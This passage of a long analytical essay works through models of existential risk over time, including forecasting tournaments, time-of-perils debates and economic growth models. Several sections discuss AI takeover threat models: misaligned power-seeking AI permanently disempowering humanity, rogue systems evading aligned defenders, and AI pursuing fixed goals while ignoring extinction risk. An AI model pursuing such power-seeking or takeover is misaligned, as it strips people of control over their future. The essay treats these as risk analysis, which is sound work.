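He also explained his 10% for AI as the product of two guesses: about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do. Suppose that each later century also has a 50% chance of bringing the first such machines, and that humanity faces no further AI risk if it keeps control through the transition. The AI risk is then 10% in the first century, 5.6% in the second and 2.9% in the third, each assuming humanity has kept control until then, and the total over all time is 20%. The risk per century falls because the transition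 is increasingly likely to be over already, even though the transition itself never becomes safer.

### Clancy's peril rate

A forecast for 2100 averages over futures in which a danger starts late, ends early or never appears. Clancy wanted the yearly risk during the dangerous period, to model whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers. This period, which he calls the time of perils, concerns engineered pandemics, not AI, and begins when small groups become able to design much deadlier viruses.

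Clancy first adjusted for the chance that the period ends early. A forecaster might give a low risk of engineered pandemics by 2100 only because she expects AI to have transformed the world, or humanity to have died out from another cause, by then. Clancy estimated the chance of such a break from other answers in the tournament. For the experts, he added a 5.1% chance of extinction from other causes to a 25% chance that the world economy grows by more than 15% in some year, which he took as a sign of transformative AI. That leaves about a 70% chance of no break by 2100. He then divided each group's pandemic forecast by its chance of no break, which raised the experts' forecast from 10.25% to 14.6%. Superforecasters thought a break much less likely, so their forecast rose only from 4% to 4.16%.

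This correction is too large. It assumes that a break at any time before 2100 would prevent pandemics for the whole period, but a pandemic in 2050 would still count if AI transformed the world in 2080. If the chance of a break is the same every year, the experts' forecasts for 2100 should rise by about a fifth, but the correction raises them by more than two-fifths. Clancy calls the correction conservative, meaning that it makes the peril look worse.

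The second adjustment is for the years before the period begins. Clancy assumed a low yearly rate q₀ until some year T and a higher rate q₁ afterwards, so that

1 − P(2050) = (1 − q₀)^(T − 2023) × (1 − q₁)^(2050 − T)

where P(2050) is the adjusted chance of a pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity by 2050. For the experts, P(2050) is 9.06% and q₀ is 0.18%. If the perils begin in 2037, fourteen years at the low rate leave a 97.5% chance of no such pandemic, and the next thirteen years must bring that down to 90.9%. This takes a q₁ of 0.53% a year. (One of Clancy's tables has 0.58%, but the formula gives 0.53%.)

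Clancy chose 2037 as the start of the dangerous period; nobody in the tournament forecast that year. The date is late enough to make the period clearly more dangerous than the present, but early enough that a small change in the date would not greatly change the rate. The same answers also fit a start in 2045 with a rate of 1.1% a year.

For extinction, he assumed that no engineered virus could kill everyone before the perils begin, and spread the adjusted forecast for 2100 over the years after they begin. This gives 0.023% a year for the experts and 0.00016% for the superforecasters, or about 2.3% and 0.016% per century. Without either adjustment, the experts' original forecast of 1% by 2100 would have given 0.013% a year. His way of modeling the dangerous period therefore raises the experts' annual rate by three-quarters from the same forecast.

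Clancy holds the peril rate constant until civilisation undergoes a major change, but the forecasts give little support for this. The experts' adjusted answers imply that the rate of engineered pandemics falls to 0.13% a year after 2050, a quarter of the peril rate. The evidence for the rise and the fall is weak, since only 14 biosecurity experts took part and most of the changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the medians. Clancy also doubts that anyone should extend the tournament's forecasts by hundreds of years. His main model assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes too much for past trends to apply, which leaves a 13% chance that they still apply after a century.

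### One set of forecasts, three curves

Sepulveda-Jimenez tested the effect of such choices in 2026. He asked how likely civilisation is to suffer an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years, a question he calls "deliberately ill-posed", and answered it with three models of the hazard.

One model was a time of perils. Another was a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between a set of conditions, each with its own risks, until it collapses. This model gives the distribution of collapse dates as well as the chance of collapse by the end of the period. In the third, the causal model, the hazard depends on how AI capabilities and the quality of governance develop over time, so the risk is an output of the model instead of an input.

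Sepulveda-Jimenez started with prior beliefs about the rates in each model and assumed that if one rate was high, others would tend to be high too. Only the natural background rate had a basis in measurement. For that he used the upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from humanity's long survival. He then updated the priors using the tournament's forecasts of extinction by 2100. He combined the groups' forecasts by partial pooling, which treats each group's answers as related but not identical evidence, so that no single group dominates. He also repeated the analysis with each group left out in turn.

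The median probability of collapse within 1,000 years ranged from about 1% in a "post-alignment" case to about 49% in a version of the causal model. These correspond to average risks of 0.1% and 6.5% per century. The gap between the models was wider than the uncertainty within any one of them, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes it almost entirely to differences in their structure. He concludes that a single figure for long-run risk mostly reflects the modeller's assumptions and should not be treated as a measurement.

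Compounding the tournament's totals at a constant rate gives answers in a similar range. The superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction by 2100 becomes 12% over 1,000 years, and the experts' 6% becomes 55%.

The chance of collapse within 1,000 years can't be lower than the chance of collapse by 2100, so the low end of the range, 1%, is incompatible with the median expert's forecast if collapse includes extinction. The name "post-alignment" suggests that this case assumes people have already solved the problem of making AI do what they intend. If so, it leaves out much of the danger the experts had in mind, and part of the gap between 1% and 49% comes from asking about different situations.

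The forecasts are also hard to apply because they concern extinction, while the models concern collapse. Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter, κ, for the relation between the two, and found that the forecasts then hardly changed his prior beliefs. This is to be expected, because a 1% chance of extinction is consistent with a 2% chance of collapse if half of all collapses end in extinction, and with a 20% chance if one in twenty does. Without evidence about that fraction, forecasts of extinction provide little information about the risk of collapse, even for this century.

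### Warnings from 2026

The tournament's participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their numbers for AI do not reflect later developments. More recent forecasts are often much higher and cover much shorter periods.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a series of lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He defines a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing their own goals are in charge and people can no longer stop them (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would count a takeover that everyone survived, so his forecast is closer to one of existential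 catastrophe than of extinction.

Christiano put the three-year risk at "something like a coin flip" if companies develop AI as fast as they can. A week later he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". The tournament's AI experts had given a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters 0.01%.

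Christiano's two figures can't be treated like the tournament's dated forecasts, because they rest on different assumptions. The 50% risk over three years applies only if developers go as fast as possible, whereas the 10% risk in the first year allows for the possibility that they slow down. He told Patel that without significant precautions the one-year risk would be well above 10%. Combining the two figures anyway would imply a 44% risk over the second and third years together, or about 25% a year. But a constant rate of 21% a year would also produce a 50% risk over three years, so the figures alone don't show whether he expects the yearly risk to rise. He did say that much of the three-year risk came after the first year.

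He also gives "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that misaligned AI stops people from living normally within a year (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*). That outcome includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement, so its probability can be twice the takeover figure without contradicting it.

None of these forecasts provides a rate for later centuries. At 21% a year, humanity would have about 1 chance in 11 billion of avoiding a takeover for a hundred years, but Christiano said nothing that commits him to that conclusion. Two people could accept his 50% estimate for the next three years and still disagree completely about the years after 2030, if one sees an AI takeover as a one-off risk and the other sees it as a continuing risk.

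## Arguments over whether AI risk ends or returns

The dispute over AI after 2030 depends on the distinction between continuing and one-off risks, which Nick Bostrom drew in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *State vs. step risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry, calls them *state risks* and *step* (or transition) *risks*, and names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Unlike a state risk, which grows with time, a step risk generally doesn't grow when the transition takes longer.

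The entry also infers that step risks account for most existential risk, since natural dangers are typically state risks and human-made dangers are much larger. But nuclear weapons are human-made, and they stay dangerous as long as anyone keeps them, so we can't tell whether AI is a step risk or a state risk just because people make it.

### One operation or many

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to heart surgery. He rejects the comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, which he attributes to Hunt, Yampolskiy and other writers. Leaving the disease untreated carries a small risk of death every day, and those risks accumulate, while the operation is dangerous only once. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it,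 so launching it raises their life expectancy as long as the risk of immediate death is below 97%.

The model assumes that AI poses no further danger after a successful launch. If AI continued to carry a 20% extinction risk per century, life expectancy after the launch would be about 340 years, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 88%. That is a small change for people alive now, and the paper considers only their interests. But humanity's chance of lasting a hundred centuries would fall from 80% to 2 in 10 billion.

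Waiting also affects the two kinds of risk in opposite ways. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to background dangers for longer. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and the launch risk is 20%, another year's delay improves the odds only if it cuts the launch risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) also analyses state and transition risks separately.

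In a footnote, Bostrom concedes that AI may arrive through a continuous process of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, but he expects his reasoning to carry over. Whether it does depends on how the danger changes from one advance to the next. Suppose companies release a new generation of AI every two years, and the fifty generations of the first century together carry a 20% risk. If all generations are equally dangerous, each carries about 0.45%, and the next century's risk is 20% again. If each is instead a tenth less hazardous than the one before, the first carries 2.2%, and all later centuries together add only about 0.12%. A gradual process can therefore behave like a one-off risk, but only if each generation makes the next one safer, for instance by helping people to test it.

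AI risk could also come from several distinct transitions. Jan Kulveit's 2023 forum post is subtitled "There will be multiple AI transitions". If there were five transitions, each with a 20% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving them all would be 33%, compared with 80% for a single transition, but the danger would still end after the fifth.

In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall adds that superintelligence might be impossible to build. Either it is possible or it isn't, so humanity doesn't face that uncertainty again each century. He quotes Talbot Page, who wrote of such cases that "there is only one 'trial.'" On this view, people escape this risk if superintelligence is impossible or if they survive its arrival. The first possibility becomes less reassuring as AI systems improve, and neither removes any other danger.

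Those other dangers matter a great deal over long periods. Ord's total of one in six for this century includes 10% for AI, about 3% for engineered pandemics and about 3% for unforeseen human-made dangers. If the AI risk ended after one century and everything else recurred, each later century would carry a 7.4% risk. Humanity would then have a 42% chance of lasting ten centuries, compared with 16% if all the risk recurred. Its chance of lasting a hundred centuries would be only about 1 in 2,400. Anyone who expects a very long future must therefore assume that AI, or something else, will remove most of the other dangers as well.

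### What could make the risk fall

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. In a passage that *High risk, low reward* quotes, he imagines life evolving on many planets until some creatures discover science and gain the means to destroy themselves. Some civilisations place limits on what anyone may do and get through this period safely, while others perish. Sagan thought humanity's power had grown faster than its wisdom and warned that if this continued, "we will surely destroy ourselves".

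Thorstad objects that neither Sagan nor Ord, who takes up the idea, explains in much detail what wisdom is, why it should grow quickly or how it would reduce the risk. Bostrom suggested that an optimist might expect humanity's "sanity level" to rise over the century as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Thorstad accepts that this could happen but thinks such trends are far too modest to end the time of perils.

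Ord's version treats humanity as a young agent that could acquire "civilisational virtues", such as prudence and patience, even if individuals change little. The first of the two virtues Thorstad examines is unity. A country with 5% of the world's population has reason to care about 5% of the victims, so uniting the world would make preventing extinction at most twenty times as important to its government. He says this is orders of magnitude less than the pessimist needs. A fall from 20% per century to 0.1%, for example, is a two-hundredfold reduction. But his calculation measures how much more a united humanity would care about extinction, and the risk could fall by much more or much less than that. Unity might also end the rivalries that lead states to build dangerous weapons.

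Thorstad's argument about patience is more convincing. Some governments have appointed commissioners or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations. But ending the perils this way would require a largely impatient public to accept great sacrifices for people in the far future. Thorstad expects voters to reject any government much more patient than they are.

The researcher Carl Shulman made a more specific case for a fall in risk in a September 2022 comment, which the forum entry *Time of perils* reproduces. He predicted that the extinction rate would probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survived, and he gave seven reasons. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters, while cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Advanced technology would let neutral countries survive a nuclear winter. Local production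 would shorten supply chains, so they could regrow after a disruption, and space settlements would survive disasters on Earth. Aligned AI, which pursues the goals people intend, would block misaligned AI. Advanced technology would also make policies stable, so that the same AI police could enforce a ban on war with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

The first five mechanisms protect against particular dangers, and none would reliably stop a hostile AI. For example, virus detectors and shorter supply chains could work perfectly and an AI could still destroy the world. The total risk can approach zero only if people are protected against every serious danger, so Shulman's case depends mostly on aligned AI and stable policies.

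Shulman developed the idea of stability with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel in *AGI and Lock-In*, which argues that advanced AI could keep institutions stable for very long periods. Human institutions change as new people replace the old and reinterpret the rules. Engineers could copy an AI's goals exactly and check the copies against one another, which would prevent this drift. The same methods would also preserve a bad arrangement. A permanent tyranny with loyal AI police might have a very low risk of extinction, yet it would be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition. Lock-in would therefore move much of the existential risk into the years when people, or AI systems, decide what to lock in.

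Shulman thought civilisation was more than 50% likely to reach a robust state. When a reader asked about the remaining risk, he suggested about one in a million per century, roughly how often he thought humanity might meet an alien civilisation. At that rate the average lifetime would be 100 million years. He excluded the possibility that people live in a computer simulation that somebody shuts down, and admitted that excluding it left the argument incomplete.

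### Why the danger might return

Shulman was responding to *The discount rate is not zero* (2022), a forum post that gives three reasons to expect continuing risk. First, existing threats persist, because AI that is aligned at first may later become misaligned and will need guarding, as nuclear weapons do. Second, new threats will keep appearing, as several have in the past hundred years. Third, dangerous technology gets cheaper, so more people can use it, as has happened with gene editing.

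The post assumes that risk will eventually settle at about 1 in 10,000 a year, a tenth of its estimate for the present, and calculates that humanity can expect another 8,200 years. It treats the long-run rate as an average of unpredictable fluctuations. One reader objected that the factors that determine the risk, such as technology, population and social values, have trends, so the risk probably does too.

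One such trend is growth in the number of dangerous actors. Another reader pointed out that a level of risk per laboratory that is acceptable with ten high-security biological laboratories might be too high with a hundred. The reader also imagined a cold war among twenty powers instead of two. Twenty powers form 190 pairs of rivals, so if each pair were as dangerous as the original two, policing would have to be 190 times as effective to keep the total risk the same.

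More powerful technology is another. If destructive inventions have made the risk high, Thorstad argues, future ones could raise it further.

The best reply is that technology also improves defence, and that a few defences might work against whole classes of weapon. For example, a detector that recognises any fast-spreading pathogen doesn't need replacing each time someone designs a new pathogen. Such defences could reduce the risk, though nobody knows whether defence will win. Shulman's other reply was that the post's conclusion required a credence of well over 99% that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. The arithmetic supports him, since even a 1% chance of his 100-million-year average adds a million years to humanity's expected future, over a hundred times the post's 8,200.

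A reader then questioned whether aligned AI could fend off misaligned AI nearly every time, and thought this danger alone might carry an extinction risk of 1% to 5% per century. At those rates, a civilisation would last between 20 and 100 centuries on average. Shulman answered that an AI could grow explosively today because so many resources are unused. Once aligned AI had claimed them, he argued, a single rogue system would be vastly outnumbered and have no special advantage. He imagined trillions of aligned AIs for every human, with rival states jointly building and inspecting the systems that enforce their treaties.

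This is a good answer to the threat of a lone rogue, but a weaker one if the aligned systems share a flaw, since trillions of copies of one program could all fail together. Large numbers also help less if an attack needs few resources. The defenders would need to have diverse systems and catch dangerous projects early.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, makes the more general claim that a system which must stay safe forever will eventually fail. As with extinction, this need not be true if the yearly risks have a finite sum, so he has to show that safety can't improve fast enough to keep the sum finite. Even if he is right, failure could be very distant. At Shulman's figure of a one-in-a-million risk per century, the chance of lasting a million years is 99%.

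Danger could also come from something unrelated to AI. *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, reports that he considered the state risks of the years before advanced AI low compared with the step risk from AI, and raises the Great Filter as a reason to doubt this. We see no sign of other civilisations, so something may stop nearly all of them from spreading. AI is a poor explanation, because an AI that destroyed its makers could spread through space itself. If the filter lies ahead of us, it is therefore more likely to be another danger. But it may well lie behind us, for instance if life rarely begins, and then the absence of other civilisations is no evidence of future risk.

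### Whether space settlement would help

Sagan thought every surviving civilisation had to settle other planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are very unlikely to devastate two planets around the same time. But natural risk is a tiny part of Ord's one-in-six estimate, and Thorstad doubts that settling other planets would help much against the larger dangers. He doubts that "a few stubborn Martian colonists" would stop an AI able to control all life on Earth, or that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth would be unable to send their pathogen to Mars. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that settlements many light years apart might have years to prepare for a spreading catastrophe. Thorstad replies that humanity won't be so spread out for many millennia, which is too late for the time of perils to be short.

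Rendall (2024) answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off. Ord considers AI risk almost completely correlated between planets, but Rendall points out that harmful information needs a receiver as well as a sender. Religious groups might leave Earth to escape its civilisation, and others to preserve humanity. Some could refuse all contact and use their own AI to enforce the ban. Rendall thinks this could work even with about ten settlements inside the solar system, since only a few would have to survive.

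One reader replied that an AI wouldn't need a receiver if it could send killer probes. A present-day spacecraft reaches Pluto in about ten years, and a settlement there would be far more fragile than one on Earth. Rendall answered that an attacker would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, and that distance would probably favour the defenders. The reader responded that an AI seeking every available resource would have a motive to attack both Earth and Pluto.

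Settlements protect humanity in the same way as Sandberg and Armstrong's backup copies, so they don't help against a danger that destroys them all at once. More settlements can even increase the danger because, as another reader argued, any one of them might invent something that destroys all the others, such as self-replicating machines. If each settlement had a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of doing so, a thousand settlements would create a risk of 9.5% per century. Settlement therefore offers little protection from AI this century, and could either raise or lower the risk in the distant future.

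### What an AI-based end to the danger requires

In *Charting the Precipice* (2023), David Bernard of Rethink Priorities identified 18 premises that might be needed to argue that aligned AI will end the time of perils and that preventing existential catastrophe is therefore overwhelmingly valuable. He took the first five from Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

| Part of the case | Premises |
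|---|---|
| Risk is high now | (1) People can build and afford AI that plans strategically; (2) they have strong incentives to deploy it; (3) aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI; (4) someone deploys misaligned AI that seeks power; (5) some such AI permanently disempowers humanity; (6) other risks are substantial but don't guarantee extinction before aligned AI arrives |
| Aligned AI lowers the risk | (7) It can solve the other existential risks; (8) it eliminates the risk of misaligned AI; (9) it stays aligned indefinitely; (10) no bad actor ever controls it; (11) no unknown dangers remain |
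| The future is large and good | (12) Aligned AI produces a lot of value; (13) human lives are good; (14) animal lives are not too bad; (15) digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad; (16) humanity meets no aliens |
| Moral framework | (17) Value adds up across lives; (18) future lives lose little value through discounting |

Premises 8, 9 and 10 correspond to three ways the danger from AI could return: someone builds a new misaligned system, an old system drifts, or control passes to someone malicious. *AGI and Lock-In* predicts that a dominant aligned AI would withstand misaligned challengers, a claim Rethink Priorities considers speculative. People might have to give up freedoms for such protection, and Bernard asks at what point that loss becomes unacceptable. Premise 7 raises political difficulties too, since stopping biological attacks could require more surveillance than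 people will tolerate.

Bernard does not estimate the probability of each premise, but gives examples in a footnote of how the probabilities multiply. If all 18 premises are necessary and independent, and each is 75% likely, the whole case has a probability of 0.56%. If each is 50% likely, the probability is 0.00038%. (For 25%, the footnote gives 0.00000015%, which is a hundred times too high.) Bernard warns against attaching much meaning to these numbers, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary.

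The product is also a poor guide to whether the danger will end, because it includes premises that have nothing to do with survival. Animal suffering, for example, might make the future bad without making it short. Humanity would even be safer if some of the early premises were false. If alignment turns out to be easy, premise 3 is false and the case for an urgent peril weakens, but humanity's chance of survival goes up. The premises that describe a lasting fall in risk are mainly 7 to 11, though the one about aliens might also count. If premises 7 to 11 are given 75% each, their product is 24%. At 50% each, it is 3%.

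Correlation between the premises can raise these figures considerably. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is very capable and easy to control, which makes each of the five premises 95% likely, and a 50% chance that it isn't, which makes each 55% likely. Every premise is still 75% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is 41% instead of 24%. The calculation is the same as for the safe and dangerous worlds, with premises in place of centuries. Critics use the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for multiplying a long list of probabilities without asking how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true.

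Premises can also conflict. Rethink Priorities points out that developers might have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, and that a weaker AI might then be unable to deal with the other dangers. Success on premise 9 would then make premise 7 less likely, and multiplying the separate probabilities would give too high an answer. The wording of premise 10 makes the answer too low, because it requires that no bad actor *ever* controls aligned AI. A society with enough well-controlled AI could survive a few criminals who had their own.

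Other routes to safety, such as the space settlement and non-AI technologies Bernard mentions, raise the chance further. An independent route with a 10% chance of success would raise the 41% to 47%. But it would also have to deal with AI, either by controlling it or by keeping anyone from building it, so better vaccines or asteroid defences wouldn't be enough. Multiplying the premises' probabilities helps show how much has to go right, but it can't give the actual probability without estimates of how the premises depend on one another, and nobody has measured that dependence.

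### Thorstad and his critics

Thorstad's paper does not address the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. He says in a footnote that whether AI could do this depends on conceptual and empirical questions that are difficult to settle in one paper. His criticisms of the arguments from wisdom and space settlement may therefore succeed without refuting the argument from AI, which Shulman considers very important.

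In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall agrees with Thorstad that protection must be permanent and cover all the major dangers. He thinks a benign "singleton", a superintelligence with a lasting advantage over all competitors, might provide such protection. He also allows for space settlement and unforeseen developments, and suggests a 5% or 10% probability that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. When a reader asked why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, Rendall replied that the figure was his subjective judgement, that 0.5% seemed too low, and that he was open to more than 10%.

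Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, restated in May the need for risk to be very low for a very long time. That December, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, replied that people should give some real credence to a future in which extinction risk is close to zero, and that even a low credence makes the expected future enormous.

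The reply's averaging is sound, but "close to zero" has to mean much less than 1% per century. If humanity had a 5% chance of reaching a state where the remaining risk was 1% per century, its chance of lasting a thousand centuries would be about 2 in a million. If the remaining risk were Shulman's one in a million per century, that chance would be almost 5%.

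## Economic models in which choices set the risk

Economists have also suggested that extinction risk may fall as people get richer, because they may be willing to pay more for safety. Their models derive the hazard curve instead of assuming its shape. The modeller specifies what creates danger, what reduces it and what people want, then works out how a society would divide its resources and how much risk would remain. Critics can dispute each assumption separately, which is easier than arguing directly about the risk in a distant year such as 2500.

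The idea comes from environmental economics. Some economists think that pollution rises while a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this rise and fall the environmental Kuznets curve.

### Wealth and the demand for safety

In a 2020 working paper, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner applied this idea to existential risk. His model economy produces consumption goods and safety goods, and workers and scientists can move between the two sectors. Safety goods include pollution control, arms treaties and laboratory protection. The hazard rate is

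δ_t = δ C_t^ε H_t^(−β)

where C is total consumption, H is total safety output and δ is a constant. The exponent ε measures how strongly consumption raises the risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. His main simulation sets ε at 0.4 and β at 0.3. Doubling consumption then raises the hazard by 32%, doubling safety output lowers it by 19%, and doubling both raises it by 7%. An economy that always spends the same share on safety therefore becomes more dangerous as it grows.

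The share spent on safety will rise if extra consumption loses value quickly enough as people get richer. The parameter γ measures how quickly. At γ = 1.5, someone who becomes four times as rich values an extra dollar only an eighth as much, so life becomes more valuable by comparison. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a person who consumes $20,000 a year and values a year of life at $80,000, or four years' consumption. If their consumption rises to $80,000, a year of life is worth $800,000 in the model, or ten years' consumption. The people in the simulation are selfish and discount their own future welfare by 2% a year, so the shift towards safety doesn't require any concern for distant generations.

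Whether the shift is large enough depends on ε, β, γ and the returns to research. Aschenbrenner measures those returns by R, the long-run growth in output per person that results from each 1% of population growth. Population growth makes the economy larger and so more dangerous, but it also supplies more scientists. If (ε − β)/β is greater than R, the danger grows faster than safety can, even if nearly everyone works on safety.

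| Effect of consumption on risk, compared with safety | Fixed share spent on safety | Society chooses the share, γ at most 1 | Society chooses the share, γ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker (ε < β) | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero | Risk falls towards zero |
| Somewhat stronger (ε > β) | Risk grows without limit | Risk settles at a constant level | Risk eventually falls towards zero |
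| Much stronger ((ε − β)/β > R) | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain | Catastrophe is certain |

Wherever the table shows risk falling towards zero, it falls exponentially, so the cumulative hazard is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely. Risk rises and then falls when consumption is somewhat stronger and γ is above 1. At first, economic growth raises the risk faster than safety spending lowers it. Later, if γ is 1.5, the hazard halves each time consumption per person quadruples. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and is still rising.

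Most studies of investment and work put γ above 1, but the other conditions are much less certain. Aschenbrenner infers that ε is probably larger than β because existential risk seems to have grown over the past century even though the share of output spent on safety seems to have grown too. He found no good data on that spending. He calls the hopeless case "surprisingly possible". He cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for R, and if R is 0.5 and β is 0.3, catastrophe is certain when ε is above 0.45, only slightly higher than the 0.4 in his simulation.

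### Getting through the danger faster

Aschenbrenner revised the model with the economist Philip Trammell, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner presented the new version at a conference in January 2025. It begins without any safety policy and makes the hazard depend on the level of technology, A. Each level combines dangers, such as a widespread ability to engineer viruses, with protections, such as vaccines. The total risk is then the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

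cumulative hazard = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

If technology advances twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level of technology and faces half the total hazard. Suppose the dangerous levels normally take two centuries to pass through, at a 20% risk per century, and everything afterwards is safe. Humanity then has a 64% chance of surviving them. At double speed, the same levels take one century and the chance is 80%.

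Stopping would permanently leave humanity at a dangerous level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard might then be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe.

This argument assumes that safer technology lies ahead. If the hazard never falls, a temporary burst of progress makes no difference to humanity's chance of surviving forever, which is zero with or without it. To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses how much of the world's possible consumption to give up for safety. If x is the fraction that people still consume, the hazard is

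δ_t = δ̄ A_t^α x_t^β

where δ̄ is a constant and β is greater than α. In their simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level and devote all the new capacity to safety, x falls by half and the hazard also falls by half.

At first, the planner gives up no consumption for safety because consumption is still scarce, and the hazard rises with technology. After a certain date, safety becomes worth some lost consumption and the hazard falls. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, which is slightly too slow for indefinite survival. If γ is below 1, the hazard settles at a constant level.

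The simulation begins in 1949 with γ at 1.5 and technology growing by 2% a year. The hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2049 at roughly 0.18%. It then declines so slowly, eventually by only 0.4% a year, that less than a tenth of the remaining hazard comes before the peak. In this model, humanity has about a 65% chance, from today onwards, of never suffering an existential catastrophe of its own making. Jumping ahead by ten years of progress today would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points.

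The benefit of acceleration also depends on safety measures speeding up along with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while technology makes the world more dangerous. Speeding up the technology alone can turn a finite cumulative hazard into an infinite one, which reduces the chance of survival to zero. The general result therefore does not apply to a company that accelerates AI without also accelerating the means of controlling it.

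### When speed itself creates danger

The case for faster progress is weaker if the danger is a transition risk. In economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model, each new technology carries a risk when people develop it and none afterwards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent such risks by making the hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Without a policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ and halves the time needed for the same progress, so it multiplies the total hazard by 2^(ζ − 1).

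If ζ is 1, the risk depends on the number of experiments, not on how soon people do them. If ζ is above 1, experiments are more dangerous when people do many at once. If a century of progress carries a 20% risk, all of it from the transition, compressing the same progress into fifty years raises the risk to 27% when ζ is 1.5 and lowers it to 15% when ζ is 0.5. Stopping progress altogether would remove this risk, which is the opposite of what happens when the danger comes from existing technology.

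A planner's response widens the range of cases in which acceleration lowers total risk. Once the planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers it as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, that limit is 5. But the formula assumes that the same spending can make many experiments safer at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases works this way, whereas protective equipment must be bought separately for each laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that this part of their work is "in no sense a thorough study" of growth and transition risk.

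Most technologies probably create both kinds of danger, so there may be a best speed of progress. Suppose existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1% a year and the current speed of progress adds another 0.4%, with ζ at 2. A hundred years of progress at this speed leaves a 61% chance of survival. The same progress at half the speed takes 200 years, but the hazard falls to 0.2% a year and the chance of survival rises to 67%. At a quarter of the speed the chance is 61% again, and if progress stops, catastrophe is eventually certain.

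The abstract of the December 2025 version, also by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, describes the risk-minimising growth rate as "typically positive" and possibly high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on that version, concludes that leaders should speed up because risk "is outrun". This doesn't follow, because the best speed can be positive and still slower than the current one, as in the example above, where it is half the current speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also deny that their conference paper is an argument against regulating risky technologies. Growth reduces risk in their model largely because it brings strict regulation sooner.

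### Growth under an AI that ignores the danger

The planner can lower the risk only while people, or machines acting for them, can change course. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner consider a future in which AI has taken over the main economic decisions. The AI's goals were fixed before anyone realised that growth was creating an extinction risk, so it spends nothing on safety. Aschenbrenner's formula for the hazard then reduces to consumption raised to the power ε. With ε at 0.4 and consumption growing by 30% a year, the hazard would double about every six years.

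Growiec and Prettner use two milder formulas for their calculations. In the first, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption:

m(t) = ε log C(t)

If consumption starts at the subsistence level, which the model sets to 1, and grows exponentially at a rate g, humanity's expected remaining lifetime is √(π/(2εg)). Quadrupling the growth rate halves this lifetime. If the risk in the first century is 20%, the expected lifetime is about 190 years, less than half of what a constant hazard would give.

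The second formula has a ceiling, m̄:

m(t) = m̄(1 − e^(−ζ(C(t) − 1)))

Here ζ sets how quickly the hazard approaches the ceiling and is unrelated to the ζ used for transition risk. Once consumption is high, extra growth no longer raises the hazard.

Growiec and Prettner calculate the highest extinction risk that a planner would accept in exchange for faster growth. The result depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With growth of 30% a year under AI and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept a risk of 1.65% a year (81% per century) if γ is 1, but only 0.0088% a year (about 0.9% per century) if γ is 1.5, because extra consumption then loses value so quickly that even enormous wealth can't compensate for much risk.

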